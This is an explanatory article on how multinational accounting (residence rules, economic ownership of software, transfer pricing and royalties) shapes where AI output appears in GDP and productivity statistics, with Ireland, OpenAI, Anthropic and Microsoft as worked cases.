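# How multinational accounting can hide or fake AI's effect on GDP and productivity

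## How national accounts assign output to a country

Anyone asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) has made a country more productive will eventually look at gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of how much an economy produces. In some countries, most clearly Ireland, GDP depends heavily on how multinational companies keep their books. On 2 July 2026, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported in *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* that the country's 2025 GDP was €602.4 billion and its modified gross national income (GNI*) was €334.0 billion. GNI* is an Irish measure that removes certain income and depreciation tied to multinationals.

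Ireland's GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025, while personal spending rose by 2.6%. Neither figure is a mistake. Sectors dominated by multinationals accounted for 50.4% of Irish output and grew by 14.5%, while sectors that mainly serve the domestic market grew by 2.2%. Someone looking for AI's effect in these statistics could infer a boom from the GDP figure or little change from the spending figure. Choosing between those interpretations requires some knowledge of how statisticians decide which output counts as Irish.

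### GDP and the three ways to add it up

Statistics offices work from a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The European Union has its own version, ESA 2010, which the Central Statistics Office follows. The newest edition of the SNA, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the basic theory of the 2008 edition, but countries will take years to adopt it. The OECD expects no broad cross-country data on the new basis before the early 2030s (*Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*, 2026). The figures that people now search for signs of AI therefore rest on the older rules, though the definitions below are, with small exceptions, the same in the old and new editions.

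The building block is value added. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the draft opening of the 2025 edition, defines it as the value of a producer's output less the goods and services it uses up in production. GDP is the total across the country:

GDP = value added of all resident producers + taxes on products − subsidies on products

Statisticians can reach the same total by adding up either final spending or the incomes that production generates. Suppose a country has two companies and no taxes. A data-centre company sells compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, to a software company for €40 million. It buys no inputs, pays €10 million in wages and keeps €30 million as profit. The software company sells subscriptions to households for €100 million. After paying for compute, it has €60 million left, pays €30 million of that in wages and keeps €30 million as profit.

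| Route | What statisticians add up (€ million) | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 40 of value added at the data-centre company, 60 at the software company | 100 |
| Spending | 100 of household purchases | 100 |
| Income | 40 of wages, 60 of profit | 100 |

The compute counts once because the software company subtracts it from its output. If the data-centre company is across the border instead, production falls to the software company's 60. Spending becomes 100 of purchases less 40 of imports, and income is the software company's 30 of wages and 30 of profit. GDP is 60 by all three measures, although households buy the same things as before.

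### Income and productivity

GDP records where production happens on paper, whoever ends up with the proceeds. National income records what residents receive:

GNI = GDP + income received from abroad − income paid abroad

NNI = GNI − depreciation

GNI is gross national income and NNI is net national income. (The 2025 edition also subtracts the depletion of natural resources from NNI.) In the Central Statistics Office's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, Ireland's GNI for 2025 is €430.0 billion, about €172 billion below GDP. Multinationals' net profit outflows of €171.7 billion account for nearly all of the difference. In constant prices, GNI grew by 0.9% and GDP by 8.0%.

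GNI is still far above GNI*, mainly because of depreciation. Statisticians subtract depreciation before crediting profit to a foreign owner, so the depreciation on a foreign-owned patent or program stays in the host country's GNI even though no resident receives it. NNI excludes depreciation, and Irish NNI for 2025 was €303.8 billion.

Productivity statistics start from the same value added:

Labour productivity = value added, adjusted for price changes ÷ hours worked

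Total factor productivity growth = growth in value added − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Growth in total factor productivity, which the OECD calls multifactor productivity, is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Suppose that value added grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and that workers receive 60% of income. Labour contributes 0.6 points of the growth and capital 1.6, which leaves 0.8 points for total factor productivity. Labour productivity grows by about 2%, of which extra capital per hour contributes 1.2 points and total factor productivity 0.8.

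The OECD suggested that US labour productivity growth of 2.2% in 2024, together with gains in information and professional services across its members, might be an early and tentative sign of AI's effect. Its early estimates for 2025 show the strongest increase in Ireland, but it warned that multinationals' activities complicate the interpretation there. Labour productivity is value added divided by hours worked, and a contract can immediately move value added from one country to another while the hours stay where the workers are. If a new contract adds 5% to a country's value added and hours do not change, labour productivity rises by 5%. Total factor productivity may rise by less, because an asset that arrives with the contract also adds to measured capital.

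### Residence and economic ownership

Two rules determine which country gets the value added. Under the residence rule, output belongs to the country where the producing unit is resident. The United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, another draft chapter of the 2025 edition, places each unit in the territory where it has its "centre of predominant economic interest". This is a place from which the unit does business on a significant scale and expects to continue, usually for a year or more. Statisticians apply the test separately to every company in a group, so a Dublin subsidiary of a Californian company counts as Irish, and so does its output. The nationality of its shareholders matters only in the step from GDP to GNI.

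The residence test works well for a bakery but rather badly for a company that consists of a registered address and a file of contracts. When a unit has few or no attributes of location, statisticians use its place of incorporation, which the parent company chooses. If a foreign company directly owns a data-centre building, statisticians create a notional resident unit to hold it, so that the building stays in the accounts of the country where it stands. They have no equivalent method for the software that runs in the building.

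Under the ownership rule, an asset belongs to its economic owner, the unit that bears the risks and takes the rewards of using it, which may not be the legal owner. The difference is clearest in leasing, where the legal owner hands over the risks in return for agreed payments, as the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) explains. An airline that takes an aircraft on a financial lease is recorded as buying it with a loan from the lessor, even though the lessor holds the title. Statisticians generally enter assets, and the flows connected with them, in the accounts of the economic owner, as the United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules* sets out. An asset's earnings are therefore assigned to the country where its economic owner is resident, and a mistake or manoeuvre in identifying the owner or its residence can assign them to a different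 country.

### Why software is hard to place

Unlike an aircraft, which has one location and one operator at a time, a program can be used by many operators in many countries at once. It changes owner when two subsidiaries of the same group sign an agreement, and nothing passes through customs. The risks can also move by contract. A subsidiary that agrees to pay for development and absorb any losses has a good claim to be the economic owner, even if every engineer works for a sister company on another continent.

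National accounts class software, research and databases as intellectual property products and count spending on them as investment. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software. Valuing a model is a separate and harder problem. Hardware is easier to account for, but Coyle and Poquiz observe that the data centres behind a single AI system may be in several countries, so statisticians struggle to credit the investment and capacity to any one of them.

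The United Nations' *Chapter 23*, the draft chapter on globalisation, contains a decision tree for finding the economic owner of an intellectual property product. It acknowledges that the necessary information is often missing inside a multinational, and supplies default answers. These defaults matter a great deal for AI companies. If a subsidiary's engineers write software and the parent reimburses the cost, the subsidiary does not own the software. Its country records an export of software to the parent, and the later earnings belong elsewhere. If a subsidiary uses the group's software and pays royalties, the royalties are an import and reduce its value added. If it uses the software and pays nothing, *Chapter 23* accepts that an imported service exists in principle, but warns that its size is unknown and prefers to leave any estimate to joint work by the national statistical offices involved.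 An office working alone will often record nothing. The subsidiary's measured value added is then higher in a year when the group does not charge for the software, even if its staff and software are the same.

The most consequential default concerns units that multinationals create to take advantage of low-tax jurisdictions. Under the guidance, statisticians should treat such a unit as the economic owner of the assets it legally owns, and not reassign the income to anyone else. They should preferably show the income separately, because these units have very little effect on employment or physical activity in the host economy. The economic ownership rule is meant to look past legal title, but here it follows title in the case where title and activity are furthest apart. If one country removed the asset from its accounts and no other country added it, the income would disappear from world GDP.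 The default avoids this, but it also allows a country where the unit has only a few employees to be recorded as the owner of an AI model that the country had no part in building.

### Profit shifting and hub economies

Companies have a strong incentive to shift profits, which means arranging ownership and prices inside a company group so that profit appears in a low-tax country. They can do this by choosing which part of the group owns the software and by setting the transfer price, the price that one part of the group charges another. Tax authorities generally expect groups to charge what unrelated companies would have agreed, but a company that licenses a unique AI model to its own subsidiary has few outside sales to compare it with, so a wide range of prices is defensible.

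When many multinationals make similar arrangements in one country, it becomes a hub economy, where they record far more output or profit than the staff and equipment there would explain. CaixaBank Research's *Ireland, the country that skews Europe's statistics* (2026) attributes Ireland's position to low corporate tax, favourable treatment of intangible assets and access to the European single market. Intangibles have made up more than half of Irish investment in recent years, over double the share in the main euro-area economies. The best-known example, described in a 2023 Irish Times column, is the iPhone. Contractors in China assemble it, but the profit goes to the Apple subsidiary that owns its intellectual property. When Apple moved that subsidiary from the Caribbean to Ireland in 2015, the profit moved into Irish GDP, although assembly stayed in China.

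All of this can happen legally and without any mistake by statisticians. More complete data can reduce ordinary statistical errors. In March 2026 the Irish office estimated GDP growth for 2025 at 12.3%, and by July it had used more complete data to cut the estimate to 8.0%. But better data will not close the gap between €602.4 billion and €334.0 billion, because most of it comes from correctly applying the international rules to companies that have arranged their affairs with those rules and the tax code in mind.

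### How statistics can fake or hide an AI effect

A booking change is a change in which subsidiary owns, buys or sells something, with no change in what people and machines do. It fakes an AI effect when it raises measured output. Suppose an American company transfers an AI model to its Irish subsidiary. Ireland records an investment and an equal import, so GDP barely moves at first, as CaixaBank Research explains for intangible assets in general. In the following years, customers abroad pay the Irish subsidiary for licences to use the model or sell access to it. Irish exports rise, and GDP and output per hour rise with them. The Irish figures then look like an AI boom, although nobody in Ireland has changed the way they work.

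Statistics *hide* an AI effect when other countries' accounts record the real gains, or when a fee inside the group absorbs them. For example, the software company from the earlier example goes back to buying its compute at home and adopts an AI model owned by a sister company abroad. With the same staff and compute, it serves a fifth more customers, and its sales rise from €100 million to €120 million. The sister company charges €20 million for the licence. Value added is €120 million less €40 million for compute and €20 million for the licence, which leaves €60 million, as before. Hours have not changed, so measured labour productivity is flat even though AI has made the workplace visibly more productive.

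The fee may be legitimate. If engineers abroad built the model, some of the gain belongs to their country, and the accounts record it through a fair licence price. But the user country's output figures look the same whether AI had no effect there or had a large effect and the proceeds left as licence payments. One transfer can also distort the figures of two countries. According to the Irish Times column, American technology companies book so much profit in Ireland that official figures understate productivity in the American IT sector. If so, part of Ireland's apparent gain is an American gain missing from the US figures.

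## Tracing where an AI company books its models, compute and sales

Whether a country's statistics show a false AI effect or hide a real one depends on contracts between companies in the same group. Outsiders can reconstruct many of these contracts from public documents. The resulting booking map shows which subsidiary owns the model, which sells to customers, which owns or rents the data centre, who buys the chips, and what payments connect them.

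| Question | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who sells to the customer? | Terms of service, invoices, value-added tax (VAT) entries | The seller may be an agent that passes the money on |
| Who owns the model? | Royalty income, lists of subsidiaries, licence terms | A home-grown model may have no value on any balance sheet |
| Who owns or rents the data centre? | Leases, energy permits, cloud suppliers' filings | The tenant may be a subsidiary in another country |
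| Who bought the chips? | Equipment on balance sheets, suppliers' filings | The buyer may never take delivery in its own country |
| What do subsidiaries pay one another? | Related-party notes, year-end debts within the group | Wholly owned subsidiaries can often omit the details |

Sales are the easiest place to start, because a contract has to name the parties. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover American schools, define "Anthropic" as Anthropic, PBC, the group's U.S. parent company. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms named Anthropic Ireland, Limited for business customers in most of Europe. But the seller may not keep the money. A subsidiary that sells as a principal reports the customer's full payment as revenue and its own payments to the group as a cost, while one that sells as an agent reports only its commission.

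The model's owner is harder to identify. American companies generally treat research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a model worth billions may not appear as an asset on any balance sheet. Royalties are a better clue, because the subsidiary that collects them usually holds the rights. National accounts assign the model to its economic owner, so it also matters which subsidiary pays for development and absorbs the losses.

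AI labs rent much of their compute, so the chip buyer is often a cloud company, and its filings may be more useful than the lab's. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract to supply Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, while Google's and Amazon's larger deals with Anthropic appear only within those companies' totals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has group-wide purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Assigning that spending to countries also requires knowing which subsidiary signed each contract and where the machines are.

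### How a group prices its internal payments

The most direct way to estimate what unrelated companies would have agreed on is to find a comparable market price, meaning the price an unrelated buyer paid for the same thing in similar conditions. If there is no such sale, groups usually pay a standard return to the company with the simpler job, which tax specialists call the routine party. Support offices and contract researchers often receive their costs plus a margin, while distributors often receive a target margin, such as a fixed percentage of sales. The company with the valuable asset keeps the rest.

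A profit split suits cases where both companies contribute something unusual. Under cost sharing, a subsidiary pays part of the development costs and in return owns the right to exploit the results in its territory. It must also pay for any technology that existed before it joined.

Suppose a European subsidiary sells €100 million of AI subscriptions and spends €10 million on its own staff and offices. Its American parent spends €60 million on the research and compute behind those sales, so the group makes a profit of €30 million. The last column shows the case where the parent spends €120 million instead and the group loses €30 million.

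| Method | Assumption | Net payment to parent (€ million) | Subsidiary's profit (€ million) | Subsidiary's profit if the group loses money (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable market price | An unrelated reseller would pay 70% of sales | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost plus a margin | Parent covers the subsidiary's costs plus 8% | 89.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Target margin | Subsidiary keeps 5% of sales | 85 | 5 | 5 |
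| Profit split | Subsidiary takes 20% of the group's profit or loss | 84 | 6 | −6 |
| Cost sharing | Subsidiary bears the parent's costs for Europe | 60 | 30 | −30 |

The same business can leave anywhere from €0.8 million to €30 million of profit in Europe, depending on how the group sets the payment between its companies. That payment also determines how much value added each country records. Groups cannot choose the method freely, because tax authorities expect it to match what each company does and which risks it bears. But a group can change those facts by reassigning contracts and risks.

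A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available, is hard to price by comparison with other sales. Labs publish what they charge users for access, but that is a different product from the right to sell a model and its successors across a whole continent, which labs rarely sell to outsiders. The value of that right can also change very fast. Rijo reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, so a fixed licence fee that looked reasonable at the start of that year would have looked far too low by the end. Tax authorities in many countries can use such later results to challenge the original price.

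Rented compute is easier to price than a model because cloud companies publish hourly rates for particular chips. The price also depends on contract length, however. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments. A group can therefore justify some range of internal rents, though a much narrower one than for a model.

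### OpenAI Ireland

OpenAI set up its Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, in March 2023. According to The Currency, an Irish business news site, the subsidiary became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users on 15 February 2024 and began to earn revenue from products such as ChatGPT. This does not necessarily mean that its accounts include most of OpenAI's European subscription revenue.

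OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a much smaller business. The company earns a cost-plus fee from its parent. It acts as an agent in customer contracts and reports that revenue net. It had 17 staff on average and €138,646 of tangible assets, including €32,742 of equipment, so it does not own a data centre. It lists no intangible assets. Its accumulated profit rose by about €406,000 that year. OpenAI as a whole had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

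The balance sheet still shows signs of large sales. At the end of 2024, other OpenAI companies owed the Irish company €127.2 million. The Irish company owed them €100.9 million and owed €27.0 million in VAT, which together come to almost the same amount, €127.9 million. A plausible explanation is that another OpenAI company collects customers' payments, while the Irish company is liable for the VAT and for the services it passes on.

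At a typical EU rate of about 21%, the VAT bill of €27.0 million corresponds to sales of about €128 million. Companies that use the EU's single VAT return for consumer sales file it every quarter, so this may be one quarter's sales to consumers. It would exclude most business customers outside Ireland, who account for the VAT themselves. Dublin's role in indirect tax has since grown. OpenAI's job advertisement *Senior Manager, International Tax* places responsibility for the group's worldwide VAT compliance there.

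The published accounts leave out the income statement, which Irish law allows small companies to withhold. They also leave out transactions with the rest of the group, under an exemption for wholly owned subsidiaries. Readers therefore cannot learn how much OpenAI billed European customers, what margin the Irish company earns on its costs, or what it pays, if anything, to use the models. Reporting revenue net makes it easier to qualify as small, because turnover is one of the legal tests of size.

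OpenAI Ireland may lose that exemption as it grows. *FDI of the Month August 2026* (Chaudot, 2026) reports that over 100 people worked in OpenAI's Dublin building and that the company planned 250 more jobs over two years. An Irish company generally loses small status once it has exceeded the limits on both staff and assets for two years running, so OpenAI Ireland should eventually have to publish full accounts. Those accounts would show whether it still reports revenue net. A switch to gross revenue or a large new royalty would mean that OpenAI had changed its booking arrangements.

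Anthropic's Irish operation has also been growing. In March 2026, IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, published *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026), which listed sales, engineering and finance among the new roles. In November, The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) described grants of options and stock through the Dublin company. Share awards are a form of pay, so if Anthropic pays its Irish company on a cost-plus basis and counts the awards as a cost, larger awards raise the Irish company's revenue. But the share of Anthropic's European income that passes through Dublin cannot be worked out from the jobs or the awards.

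### Microsoft's two Irish companies

Microsoft has much more profit to place, and it separates selling from the ownership of rights. Microsoft Ireland Operations sells the group's products and services in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft’s Irish subsidiaries paid close to $50bn in dividends to parent*, reports that the subsidiary had revenue of $93.1 billion and pre-tax profit of $5.2 billion in the year to June 2025. Its pre-tax margin was therefore 5.6%, while its parent's operating margin was about 46%.

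Such a thin margin implies that most of the money goes elsewhere in the group. Cost of sales was only $3.2 billion, which leaves about $85 billion of other costs. Much of that is probably royalties to a sister company, Microsoft Ireland Research, which licenses intellectual property to other parts of Microsoft. Microsoft Ireland Research received $76 billion in royalties and made $36 billion in profit after tax, or about $25 million for each of its 1,463 employees.

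Microsoft Ireland Research also had roughly $35 billion of costs, of which only $293 million went to staff. This fits a cost-sharing arrangement that a US Senate subcommittee described in 2012. The Irish company paid part of Microsoft's worldwide research bill in return for rights to sell the results in its region, although most of the research took place in the United States. If the arrangement still works this way, Microsoft's Irish business pays for a large amount of American research and records the remaining profit in Ireland.

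Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information*, which EU law requires, shows Irish profit before tax of $47.1 billion in the same year. The selling company's $5.2 billion and the research company's roughly $41 billion account for nearly all of it. Ireland had 38% of Microsoft's worldwide profit and 2.9% of its staff.

The report also shows that Microsoft's profit before tax was 5.7% of revenue in Germany and 5.8% in Italy, Austria and Spain. Microsoft probably pays its companies there a target margin as routine distributors, since local businesses that set their own prices would be unlikely to have such similar results, though each national figure combines several subsidiaries. If German companies became far more productive by using Microsoft's AI tools and paid more for them, most of the extra payment would pass through Microsoft's German accounts to the owner of the rights.

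Microsoft's revenue figures by country add up to about $520 billion, but heise's *Microsoft grows even faster in the final quarter* puts group revenue at $282 billion. The difference is largely sales between subsidiaries. If a customer in Spain pays Microsoft Ireland Operations, which then pays a royalty to Microsoft Ireland Research, the same money counts as revenue twice within Ireland. Ireland's $196 billion in revenue is therefore not the value of what Microsoft sells from there.

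The profit then goes to the United States as dividends. An Irish holding company paid Microsoft Corporation $48 billion in the year to June 2025, according to O'Brien. Unlike royalties, dividends distribute profit that Ireland has already recorded.

These filings show the route that AI income would take through Microsoft's accounts, but not how much there is, because they combine AI with Windows, Office and ordinary cloud services.

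### How tax rules push the choice

The figures above come from years before some of today's tax rules applied. Under the global minimum tax, a group with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on its profits in each country. Ireland ordinarily taxes trading profits at 12.5%, and since 2024 it has collected the difference from these groups through a domestic top-up tax. O'Brien notes that Microsoft Ireland Research is subject to the 15% rate.

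After the United States objected to other countries charging top-up taxes on American groups, the countries that negotiate these rules through the OECD agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. It lets American groups opt out of the top-up taxes that foreign governments would charge on profits earned outside those governments' territory. Domestic top-up taxes remain, so Microsoft's Irish profit still faces a 15% minimum. A country with a domestic top-up tax can no longer use a very low rate to attract paper profits from American groups, but a country without one still can. US tax on foreign profits then sets the minimum.

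The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 changed that floor for tax years beginning in 2026 or later. A US company that keeps a model at home and sells access abroad can deduct about a third of the eligible profit, which cuts the federal rate from 21% to about 14%. If a foreign subsidiary earns the profit, the United States taxes it at 12.6% but gives a credit for 90% of the foreign tax. Irish tax of 15% gives a credit of 13.5%, which covers the US tax. In this simple case, the group pays 15% if it books the profit in Ireland and about 14% if it books it at home. State taxes, research credits and rules for allocating expenses can reverse the order, but the difference in headline rates that once favoured Ireland has largely gone.

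The law also lets companies deduct the cost of research in the United States immediately, while they must spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. The 15-year rule applies even when an American parent pays an Irish subsidiary to do the research on a cost-plus basis. This gives companies a reason to keep both the engineers and the model in the United States.

Any response will appear only slowly in company accounts. Microsoft's financial year begins in July, so the year to June 2027 is its first under the new American rates. In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft attributed 81% of its foreign pre-tax income to its Irish regional centre, the same share as in 2023. It paid $6.5 billion in Irish corporation tax in the year to June 2026, about 31% of its worldwide tax payments, according to The Currency. Moving existing rights out of Ireland would also be expensive, because the sale could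 trigger Irish tax.

Ireland's capital allowances for intangible assets are a further incentive. A company that buys intellectual property, even from another part of its own group, can deduct the purchase price from the income the property earns. It can follow the depreciation in its accounts or spread the deduction over 15 years. For purchases since October 2017, these allowances and the related interest can offset at most 80% of that income in any year.

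Suppose an Irish subsidiary buys a model for €15 billion and earns €2 billion a year from it before the allowance. The standard allowance, spread over 15 years, is 7% of the price a year, or €1.05 billion. Taxable income falls to €0.95 billion, and tax at 12.5% falls from €250 million to about €119 million. If the group is subject to the minimum tax, a top-up may cancel part of the saving, depending on how its accounts treat the purchase. A higher price increases the allowance, but it also increases the seller's taxable gain. The 2025 US tax law excludes sales of intangible assets from the 14% rate, so a US parent selling the model would normally pay 21% on its gain.

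### Labs with little profit to shift

Most of these incentives depend on there being profit to tax. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though Rijo's figures imply an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year.

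Anthropic's headline loss for those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*), but it is a poor guide to the company's tax position or output. The loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Such a revaluation is generally not tax-deductible, and national accounts leave it out of production.

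A lab with real operating losses gains little from a low foreign tax rate, or from the American export deduction, which requires taxable income. It has more reason to keep its costs in the country where it expects taxable profit later. A cost-plus subsidiary abroad allows this because it reports a small, steady profit while the parent absorbs the loss (see the table of methods). OpenAI Ireland's 2024 accounts match this pattern, although one year's accounts are not enough to establish why OpenAI chose this arrangement.

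Past losses could also reduce the tax on moving models abroad later. US law lets a company use them to offset up to 80% of its taxable income, so a lab could shelter much of the gain from selling a model to a foreign subsidiary. But the sale would use up deductions the lab might want later, and the lab would struggle to justify a low price. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, as IDA Ireland noted, and most of that value presumably comes from its models and the people who build them.

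Cloud companies and chip designers already face the choice because they earn large profits from selling to the labs. Much of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments will become their revenue, and their existing subsidiaries and licences will determine which countries record the profit.

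## Calculating what each booking does to GDP and productivity

Company filings show who pays whom inside an AI group, but rarely how much. This section therefore uses an invented example to calculate how those payments affect GDP. A household in a third country pays €100 for an AI service that a company in home country A developed. Running the service costs €40 in compute, which covers the pay of data-centre staff in A and the return on the equipment there. The company also pays its researchers in A €15 to improve the model, and its sales staff €2. The example ignores tax, bought-in inputs such as electricity, and the data centre's depreciation.

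The customer in this example is a household abroad to keep the accounting simple. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) separates AI services that go to final users, which count directly in GDP, from those that companies use up in production. If a carmaker in A bought the service instead, A's GDP would rise only if the carmaker then produced more or spent less on other inputs.

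### One sale under three sets of contracts

If the company does everything at home, A's GDP is €115, made up of €100 in exports and €15 in research. The research counts towards GDP because national accounts treat it as an asset that the company produces for its own use. The company's books treat research as a cost and show a profit of €43.

Now suppose a subsidiary in hub country H takes over the sales work and signs the contract with the household. It pays the parent a royalty of €20 for the model and €42 for compute (cost plus 5%). H's value added is €38, made up of €2 in sales pay and €36 in profit. A exports €62 of services and still invests €15 in research, so its GDP is €77.

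Finally, suppose the hub subsidiary also owns the model, having bought it in an earlier year. It pays no royalty, but it now pays €16.20 for the research, which is the researchers' pay plus 8%. Under the IMF's *Treatment of Intellectual Property Products in Balance of Payments Statistics* (2023), such payments to a sister company for research usually count as buying an asset. The €16.20 is therefore investment in H and is not subtracted from H's output. H's value added is €100 less €42 for compute, or €58. A sells €42 of compute and €16.20 of research, so its GDP is €58.20.

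| € | All at home | Hub sells | Hub owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's exports | 100 | 62 | 58.2 |
| A's investment in research | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **A's GDP** | **115** | **77** | **58.2** |
| H's exports | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| H's investment in research | 0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| H's imports | 0 | −62 | −58.2 |
| **H's GDP** | **0** | **38** | **58** |
| GDP of A and H together | 115 | 115 | 116.2 |

The extra €1.20 in the last column is the markup on the research. Research that a company does for itself usually has no market price, so statisticians value it at cost. When the parent sells the same research to its subsidiary, the price includes a profit. The €2 markup on compute doesn't change the total, because H uses up the compute in production and subtracts whatever it paid. A statistical office that added 8% to the value of in-house research would report a total of €116.20 in all three columns.

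Between the first two columns, A's GDP falls by €38. Only €2 of this reflects work that has moved, the sales jobs, and the other €36 is profit. Between the last two columns, the same researchers improve the same model, the same data centre runs it and the same staff in H sell it, yet A's GDP falls by 24%. Its output per hour in this business also falls by 24%, because hours are unchanged.

H's figures improve without any change in its work. Value added per euro of pay in H is €19 when the hub only sells and €29 when it owns the model. The ratio can be much higher in a real hub. Microsoft's Irish research company made an after-tax profit of more than 120 times its staff costs.

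The change is easier to see in a smaller economy. Suppose H's GDP was €1,000 and A's was €40,000 before the hub took over the model. H's GDP then grows by 2%, which a newspaper might well attribute to AI. A's shrinks by less than 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary revisions. The jump happens only once, but H's GDP also includes the product's later growth. If sales and compute both double the next year, H's value added from the service doubles too, from €58 to €116.

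### What national income puts back

GNI reverses most of this because statisticians credit H's profit to its foreign owner, even if the subsidiary pays no dividend. When the hub only sells, this credits €36 of profit to A, so A's GNI is €113 and H's is €2. The €2 that A doesn't recover is the pay of the sales staff, who now work in H.

When the hub owns the model, depreciation inflates the hub's GNI. Suppose the model loses €10 in value a year. H's profit after depreciation is €58 less €2 in pay and €10 in depreciation, or €46, and only this amount goes back to A. H's GNI is therefore €12, although its residents earn just €2 from the business. H's NNI, which excludes depreciation, is correctly €2.

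| € | All at home | Hub sells | Hub owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's GDP | 115 | 77 | 58.2 |
| Profit credited to A from H | 0 | 36 | 46 |
| A's GNI | 115 | 113 | 104.2 |
| A's NNI | 105 | 103 | 104.2 |
| H's GNI | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| H's NNI | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that the model loses €10 of value a year whichever country owns it. A's NNI stays between €103 and €105, while its GDP ranges from €58.20 to €115. Someone comparing A's GDP across the three columns would conclude that A had lost half of its AI business, but its NNI falls by only €2, because of lost sales jobs.

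### Changing the royalty and the compute charge

When the hub only sells, two prices inside the group settle how the €115 divides:

A's GDP = 15 + royalty + compute charge

H's GDP = 100 − royalty − compute charge

| Royalty (€) | Compute charge (€) | Margin on compute | A's GDP (€) | H's GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 5% | 57 | 58 |
| 20 | 42 | 5% | 77 | 38 |
| 40 | 42 | 5% | 97 | 18 |
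| 51 | 42 | 5% | 108 | 7 |
| 20 | 40 | 0% | 75 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 25% | 85 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 95 | 20 |

Each euro of royalty moves a euro of GDP out of H. A royalty of €51 leaves the subsidiary a routine distributor's profit of 5% of sales. With no royalty, H's GDP is €58, the same as if H owned the model. A statistician who saw only H's output could not tell whether the hub had bought the model or was using it for free.

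Each percentage point on the compute margin moves only €0.40, so doubling the margin from 5% to 10% matters far less than doubling the royalty. But 5% may be far too low. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy and $0.2 million a year to run, while cloud companies quote annual rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million for an equivalent. If the rack lasts four years, it costs about $1.3 million a year, so the quoted rents are five to eight times the cost. Large customers negotiate discounts, but a group that owns its data centres could still defend charging its hub either cost plus 5% or something close to a market rent. In the example, a margin of 95% would leave the hub with nothing beyond its sales pay.

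Statisticians could try to ignore the payments and record production where it takes place. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' consultation draft, *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, gives an example. A customer pays €100 to a cloud group's headquarters in one country, and the headquarters passes on €60 to cover the costs of a data-centre subsidiary in another. Ideally, the data-centre country would record €100 of exports and an unpaid dividend of €40 to the headquarters. If statisticians follow the payments, the data-centre country records only €60 of exports and the headquarters country keeps a net €40. The choice changes each country's GDP by €40 but leaves GNI the same.

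The working group recommends following the payments in most cases. Even cloud companies cannot easily tell where they process a customer's data, because the location changes often. If only some countries adjusted their figures, they could count the same output twice or not at all. The working group also notes that several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services although their corporate groups have neither their headquarters nor their cloud-related intellectual property there. Following the payments still attributes these sales to Luxembourg. Where a company issues its invoices therefore strongly affects GDP, even when statisticians know that the work took place elsewhere.

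### When a licence fee counts as investment

The €20 royalty reduced H's GDP because the example treated it as a running cost. Under a different contract, the same €20 could count as investment, which is not subtracted from GDP. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), which reproduce a draft of the 2025 rulebook, set two conditions for treating a licence to use software as an asset. The licensee must expect to use the software in production for more than a year and take on the risks and rewards of ownership. These conditions also cover AI systems.

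| Contract | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Regular payments with no long-term commitment | Running cost |
| Pay-per-use access to a model in the cloud | Running cost |
| Licence for several years, with the risks and rewards | Investment |
| Large first payment, then smaller annual ones | First payment is investment, the rest running costs |
| Right to copy and distribute the software, with responsibility for support | Purchase of part or all of the original |

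The last row matters most for a hub. Suppose the subsidiary pays its €20 for a long-term right to distribute the model in its region and to support customers there. H's GDP is then €58 instead of €38. A's GDP falls from €77 to €57, because A has sold part of an existing asset, which is not production. Once the subsidiary has held such rights for some years, it will be writing off about €20 of them a year, which brings its value added after depreciation back to €38. Redrafting a licence can therefore change both countries' GDP even if the amount paid stays the same.

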